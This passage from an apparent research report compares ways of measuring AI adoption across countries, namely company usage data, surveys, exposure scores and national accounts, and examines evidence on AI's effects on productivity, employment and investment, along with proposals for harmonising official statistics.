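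Misra and colleagues say that their phone assumptions are hard to validate but don't affect the underlying desktop trends. Changes within a country are therefore more reliable than differences between countries, provided that the country's devices, phone use and share of people who send data change slowly.

### The latest figures

The table combines Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026, released on 21 September, with figures from earlier releases. The older figures come from Misra and colleagues and from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The newest come from press reports. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) is the source for the world, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, Rakt's *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA* (2026) for France, and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) for the rest.

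| | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
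| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening, and it has grown from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. But the rate in the North was 1.75 times that in the South in early 2025 and 1.78 times a year later, so use has grown at nearly the same relative pace in both.

The reporting period also changed from half-years to quarters. If the rate counts everyone who used AI at any time in the period, a shorter period lowers it, so growth between 2025 and 2026 may be slightly understated.

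### OpenAI's ranks and Anthropic's tasks

OpenAI ranks countries by consumer ChatGPT messages per person but does not publish the underlying rates. Microsoft's figures show that ranks can hide the size of the gaps between countries. In the first quarter of 2026, second-placed Singapore was 14.8 points ahead of third-placed Norway, while Hungary, in 19th, was only two points ahead of Italy, in 25th. A country can also keep its rank while use grows quickly. The US was 21st in both of Microsoft's 2026 releases, although its rate rose by 1.7 points in those three months. The unchanged rank is presumably why the trade publication MediaPost called its report *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

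A ranking by messages also combines how many people use ChatGPT with how much each of them uses it. Ten people who each send one message a day count the same as one person who sends ten. The data cover only consumer accounts, so they leave out workers who use ChatGPT through a company subscription. The data therefore understate use, especially for work, in countries where many firms have bought such subscriptions.

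OpenAI separately publishes the share of each country's messages that are related to work, a figure that does not measure how many workers use ChatGPT. A country where 2% of people use ChatGPT, mostly at work, can have a higher share than one where half the population uses it for all kinds of tasks.

Anthropic publishes more detail about its Claude chatbot. Murugan and colleagues use its figures for Claude usage per 100,000 working-age people in one week of February 2026. These figures show how large the differences between countries are, but only for one product. A country where people prefer ChatGPT or a local chatbot will have a low figure however much AI they use.

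Anthropic also reports what people use Claude for. A language model assigns each conversation to the task it fits best in O\*NET, an American list of work tasks. The company uses the same list for every country, so the results are easy to compare and need no crosswalk. But work that has no American equivalent is recorded under the nearest American task or under none. The task also describes the conversation, not the user's job, so a student who asks for help with a contract may be recorded under a lawyer's task.

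The figures for small countries are less detailed than they appear. Anthropic's release for April and May 2026, which Garg and colleagues use, covers 95 countries and 1,730 tasks. That makes about 329,000 possible combinations of country, task and month, and Anthropic published figures for 32,877 of them, or one in ten.

### Visits to chatbot websites

Web traffic data can cover many companies at once, including competitors that are unlikely to pool their own records. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website visits, to compare chatbot use across countries and demographic groups.

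The number of users is hard to estimate from website visits, because thirty million visits a month could come from ten million people who each visited three times or one million who visited every day. Traffic data also exclude use through phone apps and assistants built into messaging services, so they probably understate use most in countries where people go online mainly by phone.

Adoption rates also depend on the population they are measured against. Misra and colleagues object that a World Bank estimate based on traffic data from another firm, Semrush, covers only internet users, which leaves out about a third of the world's people. In a country where 40% of people are online and 30% of those use AI, the adoption rate is 30% among internet users but 12% among the whole population.

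### Comparison with surveys

Bick and colleagues' worker survey took place in January and February 2026, within the period of Microsoft's first-quarter figures.

| Country | Microsoft: people aged 15–64, any purpose | Bick and colleagues: workers, for their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.3% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 42.2% | 36% |
| Italy | 30.2% | 26% |

The two measures cover different populations and uses, so their levels should differ. Their rankings are harder to reconcile, because Microsoft puts the UK 11 points ahead of the US and the survey puts it 7 points behind. For both to be right, Britons would have to use AI outside work far more than Americans do.

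The American figures also conflict with each other. A little over 70% of Americans aged 15 to 64 have a job. If 43% of them use generative AI at work, they make up about 31% of the age group, and Microsoft's rate would include almost nobody who uses AI only at home or for study. Either the survey's rate is too high or Microsoft's is too low. One possible cause is that Microsoft assumes owners of other companies' computers use AI as often as Windows users do. Many Americans own Apple computers, and if they use AI more, Microsoft's American rate will be too low.

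Microsoft's figures for some EU countries are suspiciously close together. In the first half of 2025, its rate was 26.6% for Denmark and 25.4% for Bulgaria. In Eurostat's firm survey that year, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with close to 9% of Bulgarian firms. Firm surveys don't measure individual use, but a 33-point gap among firms fits badly with a one-point gap among people. Blending with the world average would compress the figures in this way, but no one can check this unless Microsoft publishes each country's opt-in rate.

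#### Two figures for China

The disagreement is largest for China. The official figure, from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the country's regular surveys of internet use, is 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Microsoft's estimate for the first half of 2025, as reported by THE Journal, is 15.4%.

The two percentages have different denominators, and correcting for this widens the gap. CNNIC divides by the whole population of about 1.41 billion. Microsoft divides by the roughly 970 million people aged 15 to 64, so its 15.4% amounts to about 150 million users. CNNIC's official count is more than three times that. Even if a quarter of CNNIC's users were younger than 15 or older than 64, its rate for people aged 15 to 64 would be about 40%.

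Microsoft's own documentation gives good reason to distrust the lower figure. Misra and colleagues warn that telemetry is limited in Russia and Iran, and partly limited in China. The list of tools includes DeepSeek and the chatbots of Baidu and Alibaba, but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. Chinese users also rely heavily on phones, for which Microsoft has no direct data.

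CNNIC's official figure could be too high, because survey respondents may include AI features inside a search engine or shopping app, which Microsoft leaves out, and a single use may be enough to qualify someone as a user. But the known faults in Microsoft's estimate for China mostly make it too low, and a broader definition would have to account for hundreds of millions of people to explain the gap between the two figures. CNNIC's figure is the better guide to how many people in China use AI, but it isn't comparable with Microsoft's figures for other countries, because nobody has measured those countries in the same way.

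The same caution applies to Russia and Iran, though Microsoft lists both among the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026.

### Do exposure scores predict use?

Company data are the only measure of use that covers enough countries to test national exposure scores. Murugan and colleagues compared their exposure scores with all three companies' figures. Exposure alone explains 77% of the variation between countries in Claude use, 81% in OpenAI's ranks and 61% in Microsoft's rates. A country whose exposure score is 0.10 higher has about 12 times as much Claude use per person and a Microsoft rate about 20 percentage points higher.

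Exposure explains almost no additional variation in AI use once income and the share of white-collar workers are taken into account. Income per head alone explains 84% of the variation in Claude use, more than exposure does. Income and the white-collar share together explain 86%, and adding exposure does not raise that figure. Adding exposure also makes no difference for Microsoft's rates, and for OpenAI's ranks it adds 0.1 percentage points.

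Exposure, income and white-collar work are so closely related that the regression can hardly separate them. With all three in the model for Claude, the estimate for exposure is near zero, but the margin of error is so wide that an extra 0.10 of exposure could go with 60% less use or with two and a half times as much. The near-zero estimate therefore doesn't prove that exposure is irrelevant.

Microsoft's rates are also a problematic test because part of their link with exposure comes from how Microsoft calculates them. The device factor raises the rate in countries with many computers, and rich countries have more computers.

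#### What the adjustment in the *Atlas* does

Garg and colleagues try to remove the effect of income from their comparison. They predict each country's exposed share of tasks from its income per head, internet use and world region, and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted values. They do the same for the measure of AI use, then correlate the two sets of differences. The adjusted correlation shows whether countries with more exposed work than predicted also use AI more than predicted.

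| Measure of use | Countries | Raw correlation with exposure | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, rank by overall use | 109 | 0.885 | 0.162 |
| ChatGPT, work-related share | 105 | 0.201 | 0.403 |
| Claude, use per person | 95 | 0.633 | −0.156 |
| Claude, work-related share | 95 | 0.342 | 0.469 |

After accounting for income, internet use and region, the correlation between exposure and overall ChatGPT use falls to just 0.162. Chance alone could produce a correlation of that size with 109 countries, so there is little sign that exposure helps to predict how much people use ChatGPT once those three factors are known.

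It may seem odd that an adjustment can strengthen a correlation, as it does for the work-related share. A simplified calculation with income as the only control shows how. If *r* is the raw correlation between exposure and use, and *a* and *b* are the correlations of exposure and of use with income, the adjusted correlation is

(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

In an illustrative case, exposure has a correlation of 0.9 with income. If overall ChatGPT use has a correlation of 0.95 with income, controlling for income reduces the correlation between use and exposure from 0.885 to 0.22, because income accounts for nearly all of it. If the work-related share is unrelated to income, *b* is zero and controlling for income raises the share's correlation with exposure from 0.201 to 0.46. Income then accounts for most of the variation in exposure between countries but has nothing to do with the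 work-related share, so removing its effect makes the link between exposure and the share clearer. These correlations with income are assumptions, but the results are close to the *Atlas* figures.

A high raw correlation between exposure scores and AI use is weak evidence because both rise with income. Car ownership would correlate with ChatGPT use for the same reason. Adjusting for income gives a harder test but introduces its own bias. Rich countries use more AI partly because they have more office work, so the adjustment also removes some of the effect that exposure is supposed to capture. What remains is small, and errors in the exposure scores and usage data make up a larger share of it.

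The adjusted correlation of about 0.4 with the work-related share is the most encouraging result, because an index of work tasks should predict use for work better than use for entertainment. The correlation still leaves about 84% of the remaining variation unexplained. It also concerns only how existing users use ChatGPT, so it can't show that exposure predicts how many workers adopt it.

#### Tests within countries

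Comparing tasks within a country avoids the problem of income differences between countries. Garg and colleagues compared their American labels with the share of work-related ChatGPT messages in the US that concern each of 164 work activities. The rank correlation with these shares is only 0.19 for overall exposure, but 0.40 for exposure to software that drafts, translates or summarises information, and −0.27 for exposure to robots and other machines that do physical work. This is what one would expect if the labels identify the kind of work that chatbots do.

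Anthropic's data allowed a more demanding test. It examined whether a given activity takes up a larger share of Claude use in countries where the *Atlas* rates it as more exposed, comparing each activity's share in a country with its share worldwide and removing all overall differences between countries. For individual tasks, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure goes with a rise of only 0.02 standard deviations in relative use. For 34 broad activities, the rise is 0.19 standard deviations. The country-specific labels therefore contain some information about broad kinds of work and almost none about single tasks.

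Both sides of this test use the O\*NET list, so it can't detect local work that the list leaves out.

A comparison with Eurostat's firm survey shows a similar limit. The country-specific labels improved predictions of how many firms use AI in most European countries. But once Garg and colleagues removed the average of each country and each industry, the correlation between exposure and use was −0.30. The labels helped show which countries use more AI, but not which industries are unusually quick to adopt it in a particular country.

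## Linking AI use to productivity, jobs and investment

Surveys and usage records show who uses AI, but governments also want to know whether firms that use it produce more, employ fewer people or pay them differently. To find out, researchers have to compare AI users with similar non-users, using data on AI use, occupation, industry, pay and output for the same people, firms or industries. Statistical offices collect all five, but seldom in one survey, and they publish each at a different level of detail.

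### Which records fit together

| Record | Finest published detail | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| AI use by firms, Europe | Country by industry, or country by firm size | Yearly |
| AI use by people, Europe | Country by age, education or employment status | Yearly |
| Output per worker, Europe | Country by industry | Yearly |
| AI use by firms, US | Industry, state or firm size | Every two weeks |
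| Employment and occupation, US | Answers from about 65,000 households | Monthly |
| Pay and job counts, US | Occupation by industry and area | Yearly |

Researchers can join two published tables only through the columns they share. The European tables on firms' AI use and on output per worker both list country and industry, so researchers can check whether output per worker grows faster in industries where more firms use AI. Neither table includes occupations, so researchers can't use them to tell whether clerks lost jobs while engineers gained them.

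The American surveys of households and pay record detailed occupations but have no question on AI. Goldschlag explains in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that researchers therefore attach exposure scores to the occupation codes, which measure potential rather than actual use. The household survey is also too small for some of the most pressing questions, such as what is happening to programmers aged 22 to 25.

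American data on firms have other gaps. To protect confidentiality, the Census Bureau withholds about 28% of the state-level figures in the survey it runs every two weeks. Its much larger Annual Business Survey has asked detailed questions about AI, but not every year, and the answers covering 2020 to 2022 came out only in autumn 2024.

### Industries with more AI users

Bick and colleagues did the European comparison for 29 countries (the EU members, Norway and Serbia) and ten broad industries. They estimated

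*g* = *β* × *a* + country effect + industry effect + error

where *g* is the yearly growth of output per worker in one industry of one country, and *a* is the share of firms there that used AI in early 2025. The country effect removes whatever speeds up all industries in a country, and the industry effect removes whatever speeds up an industry across Europe. What remains is whether, for example, Danish construction grew unusually fast for Denmark and for construction, and whether it also uses unusually much AI.

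| Period | Main estimate of *β* | Other versions | Extra growth over the whole period for 10 points more adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 0.025 | 0.010–0.022 | 0.4–1.0 points, not significant |
| 2019–2024 | 0.100 | 0.048–0.074 | 2.4–5.0 points |
| 2022–2024 | 0.259 | 0.108–0.146 | 2.2–5.2 points |

The other versions leave out extreme growth rates, the volatile utilities industry, or both. All the estimates for 2022–2024 are statistically significant, but those for 2019–2024 are no longer significant when utilities are excluded.

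The first row checks whether AI use in 2025 predicts growth before 2019, when few firms used AI. As expected, it doesn't, so today's heavy users of AI are unlikely to be simply industries that have always grown faster. Something else that changed after 2019, such as remote work, could still have favoured the same industries. Faster growth could also have led to more AI use, because an industry that did well in 2023 had more money to spend on AI by 2025.

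The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. Suppose 10 more firms in every 100 use AI and this raises the industry's output per worker by 2.2–5.2%. If those firms are of average size, each would have to become 22–52% more productive. If they employ twice as many people as the average firm, each would still have to become 11–26% more productive.

Workers report much smaller gains. In the surveys by Bick and colleagues, people who used AI in the previous week estimated that it saved them 5.8% of their working hours on average. At that rate, 10 more users per 100 workers would raise output per worker by about 0.6%. This estimate may be somewhat low, because the researchers counted any saving of less than an hour a week as zero, and because AI can also improve quality or work without a worker's involvement. But these factors are unlikely to raise 0.6% to several percent, so part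 of the industry result probably reflects other differences between industries.

#### The American version

Bick and colleagues had to use a different test for the US. They measured AI use by the share of workers in each industry who reported using it, because until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI in production. With one country, they had only one observation per industry, so they could not include country and industry effects. Instead, they subtracted each industry's 2015–2019 growth trend from its growth since 2019 or 2022.

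By the third quarter of 2025, industries with more AI users had risen further above their earlier trend. Adoption ten percentage points higher was associated with 3.7 points of extra growth since 2019, or 2.9 points since 2022. These figures resemble the European ones but rest on thinner evidence. The worker surveys cover about 17 industries per country, so the true American correlation, estimated at 0.49, could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. Subtracting the earlier trend also adds noise, because an industry that happened to have a few bad years before 2019 will appear to have sped up since.

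The American estimates imply that the 11-point gap in AI use between American and European workers has added 3 to 4 points to the US productivity lead. Workers' reported time savings, 2.3% of all working hours in the US and 1.4% in the six European countries, imply a US lead of about 0.9 points. Bick and colleagues consider the two kinds of evidence broadly consistent, and both favour the US, but the first estimate is about four times the second.

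Bick and colleagues say they have not established cause and effect, and they urge caution because AI has spread so recently. The short period could also hide productivity gains. Goldschlag cites a study of American manufacturers in which productivity fell after firms adopted AI but rose later.

### Running one program in many countries

Records of individual firms allow much closer comparisons than industry averages, because a statistical office can link a firm's answers about AI to its sales, staff and accounts. But these records are confidential, and researchers can usually work with them only under strict national rules. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles much of the world's comparable economic data, therefore sends the analysis to the records. Slides by the OECD (2026) describe how this works:

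1. OECD staff write one statistical program that treats every country's data in the same way.
2. In each country, experts with access to the confidential records run it, for example inside a statistical office or another secure facility.
3. They send back summary tables, such as the share of firms using AI, and the results of regressions. The records stay where they are.
4. OECD staff and the national experts check the results for consistency.

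The OECD's researchers get a separate regression for each country and compare the results. In principle they could combine all the firms without moving any records. An ordinary regression needs only the sum, over all firms, of each variable multiplied by itself and by every other variable. If every country exported these totals for its own firms, adding them up would give the same coefficients as a single regression on all the firms. The statistical offices would still have to check that no total reveals a single large firm. Running the same program in every country also can't make up for differences in what the questionnaires cover.

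*A portrait of AI adopters across countries* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2023) first applied the method to AI, in 11 countries. According to a VoxEU column on the study, the firms that use AI most are larger, have stronger digital capabilities and were probably more productive already. If so, the productivity gap between users and non-users reflects both the effect of AI and advantages that users had before adopting it.

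*Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) extended the work to 15 countries and four other technologies, including robots and 3D printing. Large firms were on average 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than small firms with similar characteristics, and the gap ranged from 5 to 37 points across countries. AI users were also between 7.7% (France) and 31% (Belgium) more productive than non-users.

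Most of this advantage disappears once the researchers account for staff skills and other digital technology, such as cloud computing. After this adjustment, only two of ten countries still had a statistically significant gap. The summary of *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* on the OECD's website attributes part of the advantage to skills and technology, particularly for AI.

AI may still have an effect in the other eight countries. In a small national sample, a real gap of a few percent can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The added measures may also remove some of AI's own effect. If a firm hires computer specialists because it has started using AI, gains that it would not have had without AI appear in the regression as an effect of the specialists.

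The age of the data is a bigger limitation. The surveys date from 2017 to 2023, before most firms had generative AI, and the years differ between countries. The difference between France and Belgium may partly reflect when and how each country's survey was done. The results mainly describe machine learning and similar tools in a small group of early users. Only 4–10% of firms used AI in the most recent surveys.

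#### Separating AI's effect from firms' head start

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) try to measure the causal effect of AI adoption, using survey answers and financial accounts from more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the US. In place of each European firm's own decision to adopt AI, they use the adoption rate among similar American firms. A good year may lead a Spanish manufacturer to buy AI, but it cannot change whether similar American manufacturers do.

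With this method, AI raises output per worker by about 4% in the short run. Pay rises in the firms that adopt it, employment does not change, and medium-sized and large firms gain most. The method assumes that American adoption rates are related to a European firm's productivity only through that firm's own use of AI. The assumption would fail if, for example, the kinds of firms suited to AI were also benefiting from a boom in demand on both continents.

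If 10 more firms in every 100 adopted AI and each became 4% more productive, output per worker in the industry would rise by about 0.4%, or 0.8% if the adopters were twice the average size. Both figures are close to the 0.6% implied by workers' reported time savings and well below the 2–5 percentage points in the industry comparison. The smaller figures are the better guide to AI's effect on productivity by the mid-2020s, though newer tools may have larger effects.

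### Do studies of several countries agree about jobs?

Bick and colleagues repeated their European comparison using employment instead of productivity. Between 2019 and 2025, AI adoption that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with employment growth that was 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points lower, depending on the version of the estimate, but none of these estimates is statistically significant. For 2022–2025, the estimated difference is smaller, at 0.4 to 1.3 points. In the US, they found essentially no relationship. In August 2026, Bick and colleagues again reported no evidence of job losses at the industry level.

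The European result is weaker evidence of "no effect" than it sounds, because the main estimate for 2019–2025 is compatible with anything from about four points less employment growth to half a point more. The check on 2015–2019 is also less reassuring than it was for productivity. In the main version, industries that later used more AI were already adding jobs significantly faster in that period, though the difference is not significant in the other versions. If those industries would otherwise have kept growing faster, they have since slowed down, and AI is one possible reason.

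Industry totals also don't show changes between occupations. A bank that replaces 100 clerks with 100 engineers still has the same number of staff. Studies of occupations can detect such a change, but they depend on occupation codes and exposure scores. Bick and colleagues cite a study by Albanesi and colleagues in which the employment share of exposed occupations in 16 European countries rose between 2011 and 2019. Estimates by Bertamini and colleagues go in the opposite direction.

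| Study | What it compares | Needs occupation codes | Employment result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | Industries in 29 European countries; US industries | No | No clear link with AI use |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Firms in the EU | No | No change in the short run |
| Albanesi and colleagues | Occupations in 16 countries, 2011–2019 | Yes | Exposed occupations gained |
| Bertamini and colleagues | Nine occupation groups in 27 countries | Yes | Negative, mostly not significant |

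The two studies that need no occupation codes agree, while the two that need them have opposite results. Differences in coding may explain part of the disagreement, but nobody has rerun the studies with the same codes and scores, so it is unclear how much. The studies also differ in other ways. Albanesi and colleagues' data end before generative AI existed, and occupations that gained from the software of the 2010s may lose from chatbots. Bertamini and colleagues compared years in which firms hired more or fewer AI specialists, rather than measuring whether exposed occupations grew.

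Coding errors that stay the same over time mostly blur the comparison, as errors in exposure scores do, but a change in coding can create a false effect. Suppose a country has 200,000 clerks, and its statistical office updates its index of job titles in a way that reclassifies 10,000 of them as technicians. Recorded clerical employment falls by 5%, about twice the largest European estimate above, although nobody has lost a job.

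Researchers reach different conclusions even within one country and one survey. Goldschlag lists American studies that combine the monthly household survey with exposure scores. One finds little difference between more and less exposed workers, while another finds that exposure is associated with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Since the studies use the same survey, the disagreement must come from their choice of scores, periods and methods.

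In the Census Bureau's detailed survey of winter 2025–26, more than 95% of firms said AI had not changed their number of employees, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. These answers are useful evidence about firms that already employ people in 2026, but managers may not know how many people they would have hired without AI. Goldschlag expects such answers to become less reliable the longer firms use AI.

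The best evidence on individual workers comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard, cited by Bick and colleagues, used data through 2024 and found no meaningful effect of AI use on employment or earnings in a small number of highly exposed occupations. Their study measures AI use, not just exposure to AI. Nobody has yet done the same for several countries with common occupation codes.

### AI spending in national accounts

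Productivity also depends on how much firms invest. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the productivity gain in their study to workers having more capital, so a country needs data on its firms' AI investment to estimate how much growth AI accounts for. National accounts, the system behind figures such as GDP, divide investment into assets such as computer hardware, software and databases, telecommunications equipment, and research. AI spending is spread across all of these assets, and until recently it was not recorded separately.

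Under these rules, much of the spending doesn't count as investment. If a firm pays programmers €10 million to build an AI system for its own use, the accounts add €10 million of investment to the firm's output. If a similar firm pays €10 million for subscriptions to someone else's AI, the accounts subtract the cost, as they would an electricity bill. If the second firm's supplier is abroad and other things are equal, GDP that year is €20 million higher with the first firm than with the second. A country that rents its AI from American companies can thus appear to invest far less than one that builds its own, even if workers in both use AI equally.

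Price changes also complicate measures of investment. If computing power costs half as much as last year, a firm that spends the same amount buys twice as much. In *Business investment in the face of the digital transformation*, Gal, Hooley and colleagues (2026) found that their results on digital investment held up when they used other price indices and counted rented services.

Investment figures in press announcements cannot replace those in accounts. The OECD's page *Measuring AI investment* notes that some announced figures are actual spending, while others are soft commitments or political plans that stretch over several years.

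#### The OECD's estimate for the EU

*Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI investment in each EU country by multiplying the country's total for each kind of spending, mostly taken from official statistics, by an estimated AI share. The shares come from patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics. For software, for example, the share is the number of AI patents divided by the number of patents in information and communication technology (ICT).

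This gives €257 billion of AI investment for the EU in 2023, about 73% of it private. The total includes much more than national accounts count as investment. Skills make up €105 billion, nearly all of it pay for AI specialists, and another €23 billion goes to brands, design and the organisation of firms. Only about half the total, €129 billion, goes to research, data and equipment. The European Commission's research centre had earlier estimated €12.7–16 billion for 2020. Three years of growth cannot plausibly explain a difference of 16 to 20 times, so most of it must come from definitions and methods.

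The shares produce odd results for individual countries. In Lithuania, the AI share of ICT patents is 133%, which is possible because AI and ICT patents are defined separately. Lithuania's estimated AI investment in software and databases is therefore €1.74 billion, more than the roughly €1.3 billion it spent on them in total. Romania has no AI patents in the data, so its AI investment in software is estimated at zero, even though 57% of its ICT specialists count as AI specialists.

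Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the shares, and they tested alternatives that rely less on patents. The EU total fell by only 6%, to €242 billion, but Romania's rose from €3.8 billion to €6.7 billion and France's fell from €44 billion to €37 billion. The researchers also give a range of €220–294 billion, calculated by raising and lowering each share according to how much it varies between countries. This range is not a conventional margin of error, because the shares could be too high, or too low, in every country.

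Patents are a poor guide to the AI that most firms buy because they record where people invent AI, and a hospital or shop can use AI that someone patented elsewhere or never patented. The estimates of AI investment are also unsuitable for testing whether it raises productivity, since a country's estimate rises whenever it spends more on software of any kind.

#### The 2025 international standard

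In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new version of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for compiling national accounts. According to Fonteneau and colleagues, it includes AI as an intellectual property product for the first time, alongside software and research.

| Spending | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Building an AI system for the firm's own use | Investment, in a new class for software that shows AI as a separate item |
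| Producing the data to train it | Investment, in a separate class for data and databases |
| Recurring data services that the system needs | Running cost |

The new class should make AI investment visible, but the figures will probably be conservative. Accountants value a system that a firm builds for itself at cost plus a mark-up, and a successful system may be worth far more. The AI line will also leave out part of what a system cost, because training data are recorded separately. Subscriptions remain a running cost, so the accounts will still miss much of the spending in countries that mainly use foreign AI.

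Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates under the new rules by 2029–2030, with earlier trial figures from the most advanced statistical offices. Asking firms directly may be quicker. Goldschlag reports that the 2025 round of the US Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey was due to include a question on AI spending across a broad set of industries. Those answers will take time too, because by mid-2026 the Bureau had published only the survey's 2023 results.

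## What a shared statistical system would need

In February 2021, G20 officials held a workshop on measuring AI in official statistics. The G20's background paper, *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Official Statistics*, listed four questions: whether countries could agree on a working definition of AI for business surveys, how they could make those surveys easier to compare, what administrative and private data could contribute, and how the G20 could support comparable indicators and help countries produce them.

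Statistical agencies have since answered parts of each question, mostly for their own country or region. Nearly every component of a shared system now exists somewhere, but few countries use the same components.

### One definition and a few shared questions

A common definition and common rules on whom to survey would remove the differences between countries that come only from survey design. The G20 paper compares some of the first official results, which show how large these differences can be.

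| Country | Year | Firms covered | All firms using AI | Firms with 250+ employees using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2017 | 20+ employees | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Denmark | 2019 | 10+ employees | 6.0% | 23.5% |
| France | 2018 | 10+ employees | 11.4% | 20.7% |
| Japan | 2017 | 100+ employees | 14.1% | – |
| South Korea | 2018 | Workplaces with 10+ employees | 2.1% | 13.9% |

Japan has the highest overall rate of AI use among firms partly because its survey left out those with fewer than 100 employees. France's reported overall rate is almost twice Denmark's, but Denmark's is higher among large firms. The surveys also defined AI differently. South Korea's gave voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa as examples, while France's covered any technology that computerises cognitive tasks, including biometrics.

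Agreeing on a definition would not be enough, because many respondents skip the introductory text of a questionnaire. Adding examples makes the text clearer but longer, so more people skip it. Eurostat avoids this problem by giving respondents a list of technologies to tick. A shared set of core questions for firms could use such a list and also ask what the firm uses AI for, how many of its staff use it, and how often. Each question needs a fixed period, such as the past three months.

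Eurostat's surveys already provide most of this in Europe, and the EU's July 2026 regulation makes the listed household variables compulsory for member states. Outside Europe, each statistical office decides for itself. The St. Louis Fed researchers want the American and European firm surveys to converge, though they concede this is "easier said than done".

In September 2026, Canada added questions on generative AI to its Labour Force Survey, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Market Indicators* (2026). This is probably the most useful place for them, because the survey already records people's occupations and so can show which occupations use AI without any exposure scores. But the new questions begin by asking whether people are aware of generative AI, and asking that first lowered reported use in Bick and colleagues' American experiment. One person also answers for the whole household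 and may not know what the others do at work.

Adding a few questions to existing surveys takes respondents little time. If a question takes 30 seconds, adding one to the US Census Bureau's two-weekly survey would take its roughly 20,000 respondents about 170 hours per round, or 4,300 hours a year. Adding five such questions to the Bureau's Annual Business Survey, which goes to between 300,000 and 850,000 businesses, would take up to 35,000 hours if every business replied. Online panels are also inexpensive. At the prices Bick and colleagues paid, 3,000 responses in each of seven countries cost less than $100,000, not counting the researchers' own time.

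### Old and new wording side by side

When a survey question is reworded, asking half the sample the old version and the other half the new one directly measures the resulting break in the series, without adding questions for any respondent.

When the Census Bureau dropped "producing goods or services" from its AI question in 2025, it could have asked half the firms the old question and half the new one. With about 20,000 replies per round, each half would have had about 10,000 firms. At an AI-use rate of 20%, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, somewhat more after weighting, so one round would have been enough to measure a jump of about seven points. A smaller office with 5,000 replies could measure a break to within about 2.2 points.

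The drawback of splitting the sample in half between two versions is that each version's margin of error grows by about 40%. The loss of precision matters most for table cells with few respondents. The Census Bureau, which already withholds many state-level figures, would have to withhold more during the overlap. A statistical office could limit this loss by publishing detailed tables only for the two halves combined, after adjusting one half for the measured difference.

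### Crosswalks with match types and weights

If an official crosswalk included match types and weights, researchers would not have to guess how to split and average occupation groups. Neither the European Commission's table for ESCO and O\*NET nor the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' table for ISCO-08 includes weights, and only the Commission's table gives full match types.

The table needs separate weights for each country, or at least for groups of countries with similar economies, because a single weight for each pair of codes would apply one country's job mix to all the others. It should also give the date when the office measured the weights.

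The ILO is the natural body to run such a table because it is responsible for ISCO. Linking 30 national systems to ISCO takes 30 tables, while linking them directly to one another would take 435. Going through ISCO loses some detail, so countries that are compared often, such as the US and the UK, may want a direct table as well.

A standing team led by the Australian Bureau of Statistics now maintains the international industry classification between revisions, according to the UN Statistical Commission's *Report of the Committee of Experts on International Statistical Classifications* (2025). The team has published a list of problems to work on and a table linking the classification's fourth and fifth versions. A similar team for the occupation classification could correct errors as users report them, instead of waiting for the next revision.

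### Coding the same jobs twice

In dual coding, coders classify the same jobs under two systems to measure how the categories correspond. When the UK moved from its 2000 to its 2010 occupational classification, the Office for National Statistics coded Labour Force Survey records under both. Managers made up roughly 15% of workers under the old version and 10% under the new one, while professionals made up about 14% and 19%. The 2010 version defined managers more narrowly and moved nurses from associate professionals to professionals. Without dual coding, the change in classification would have looked like a one-third fall in the number of managers.

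An office can use the same sample to convert its older figures. In a hypothetical example, coders take 1,000 clerks and 800 technicians under the old classification and recode them under the new one.

| Old code | Sample | Clerks under the new code | Technicians under the new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 100 (10%) |
| Technicians | 800 | 40 (5%) | 760 (95%) |
| Total | 1,800 | 940 | 860 |

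Suppose an earlier survey of the same size found 1,200 clerks and 600 technicians under the old codes. Under the new codes, it would have found 1,110 clerks (90% of 1,200 plus 5% of 600). The number of clerks therefore fell from 1,110 to 940, or by 15%. A researcher who compared the published figures without converting them would report a fall from 1,200 to 940, or 22%, and might blame AI for the difference.

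The conversion assumes that the shares were the same in the earlier year, which becomes less likely the further back it goes. It is also imprecise for small occupations. An occupation with 0.1% of workers has about 50 people in a sample of 50,000. If half of them move to a new code, the margin of error on that share is about 14 percentage points.

Coding errors can also look like real differences between classifications. Two coders working independently often disagree even when they use the same classification, as the two centres in the East Asian lymphoma study did. If different people assign the old and new codes, much of the movement in the table may be noise. An office can measure this noise by having two coders independently code part of the sample in the old classification.

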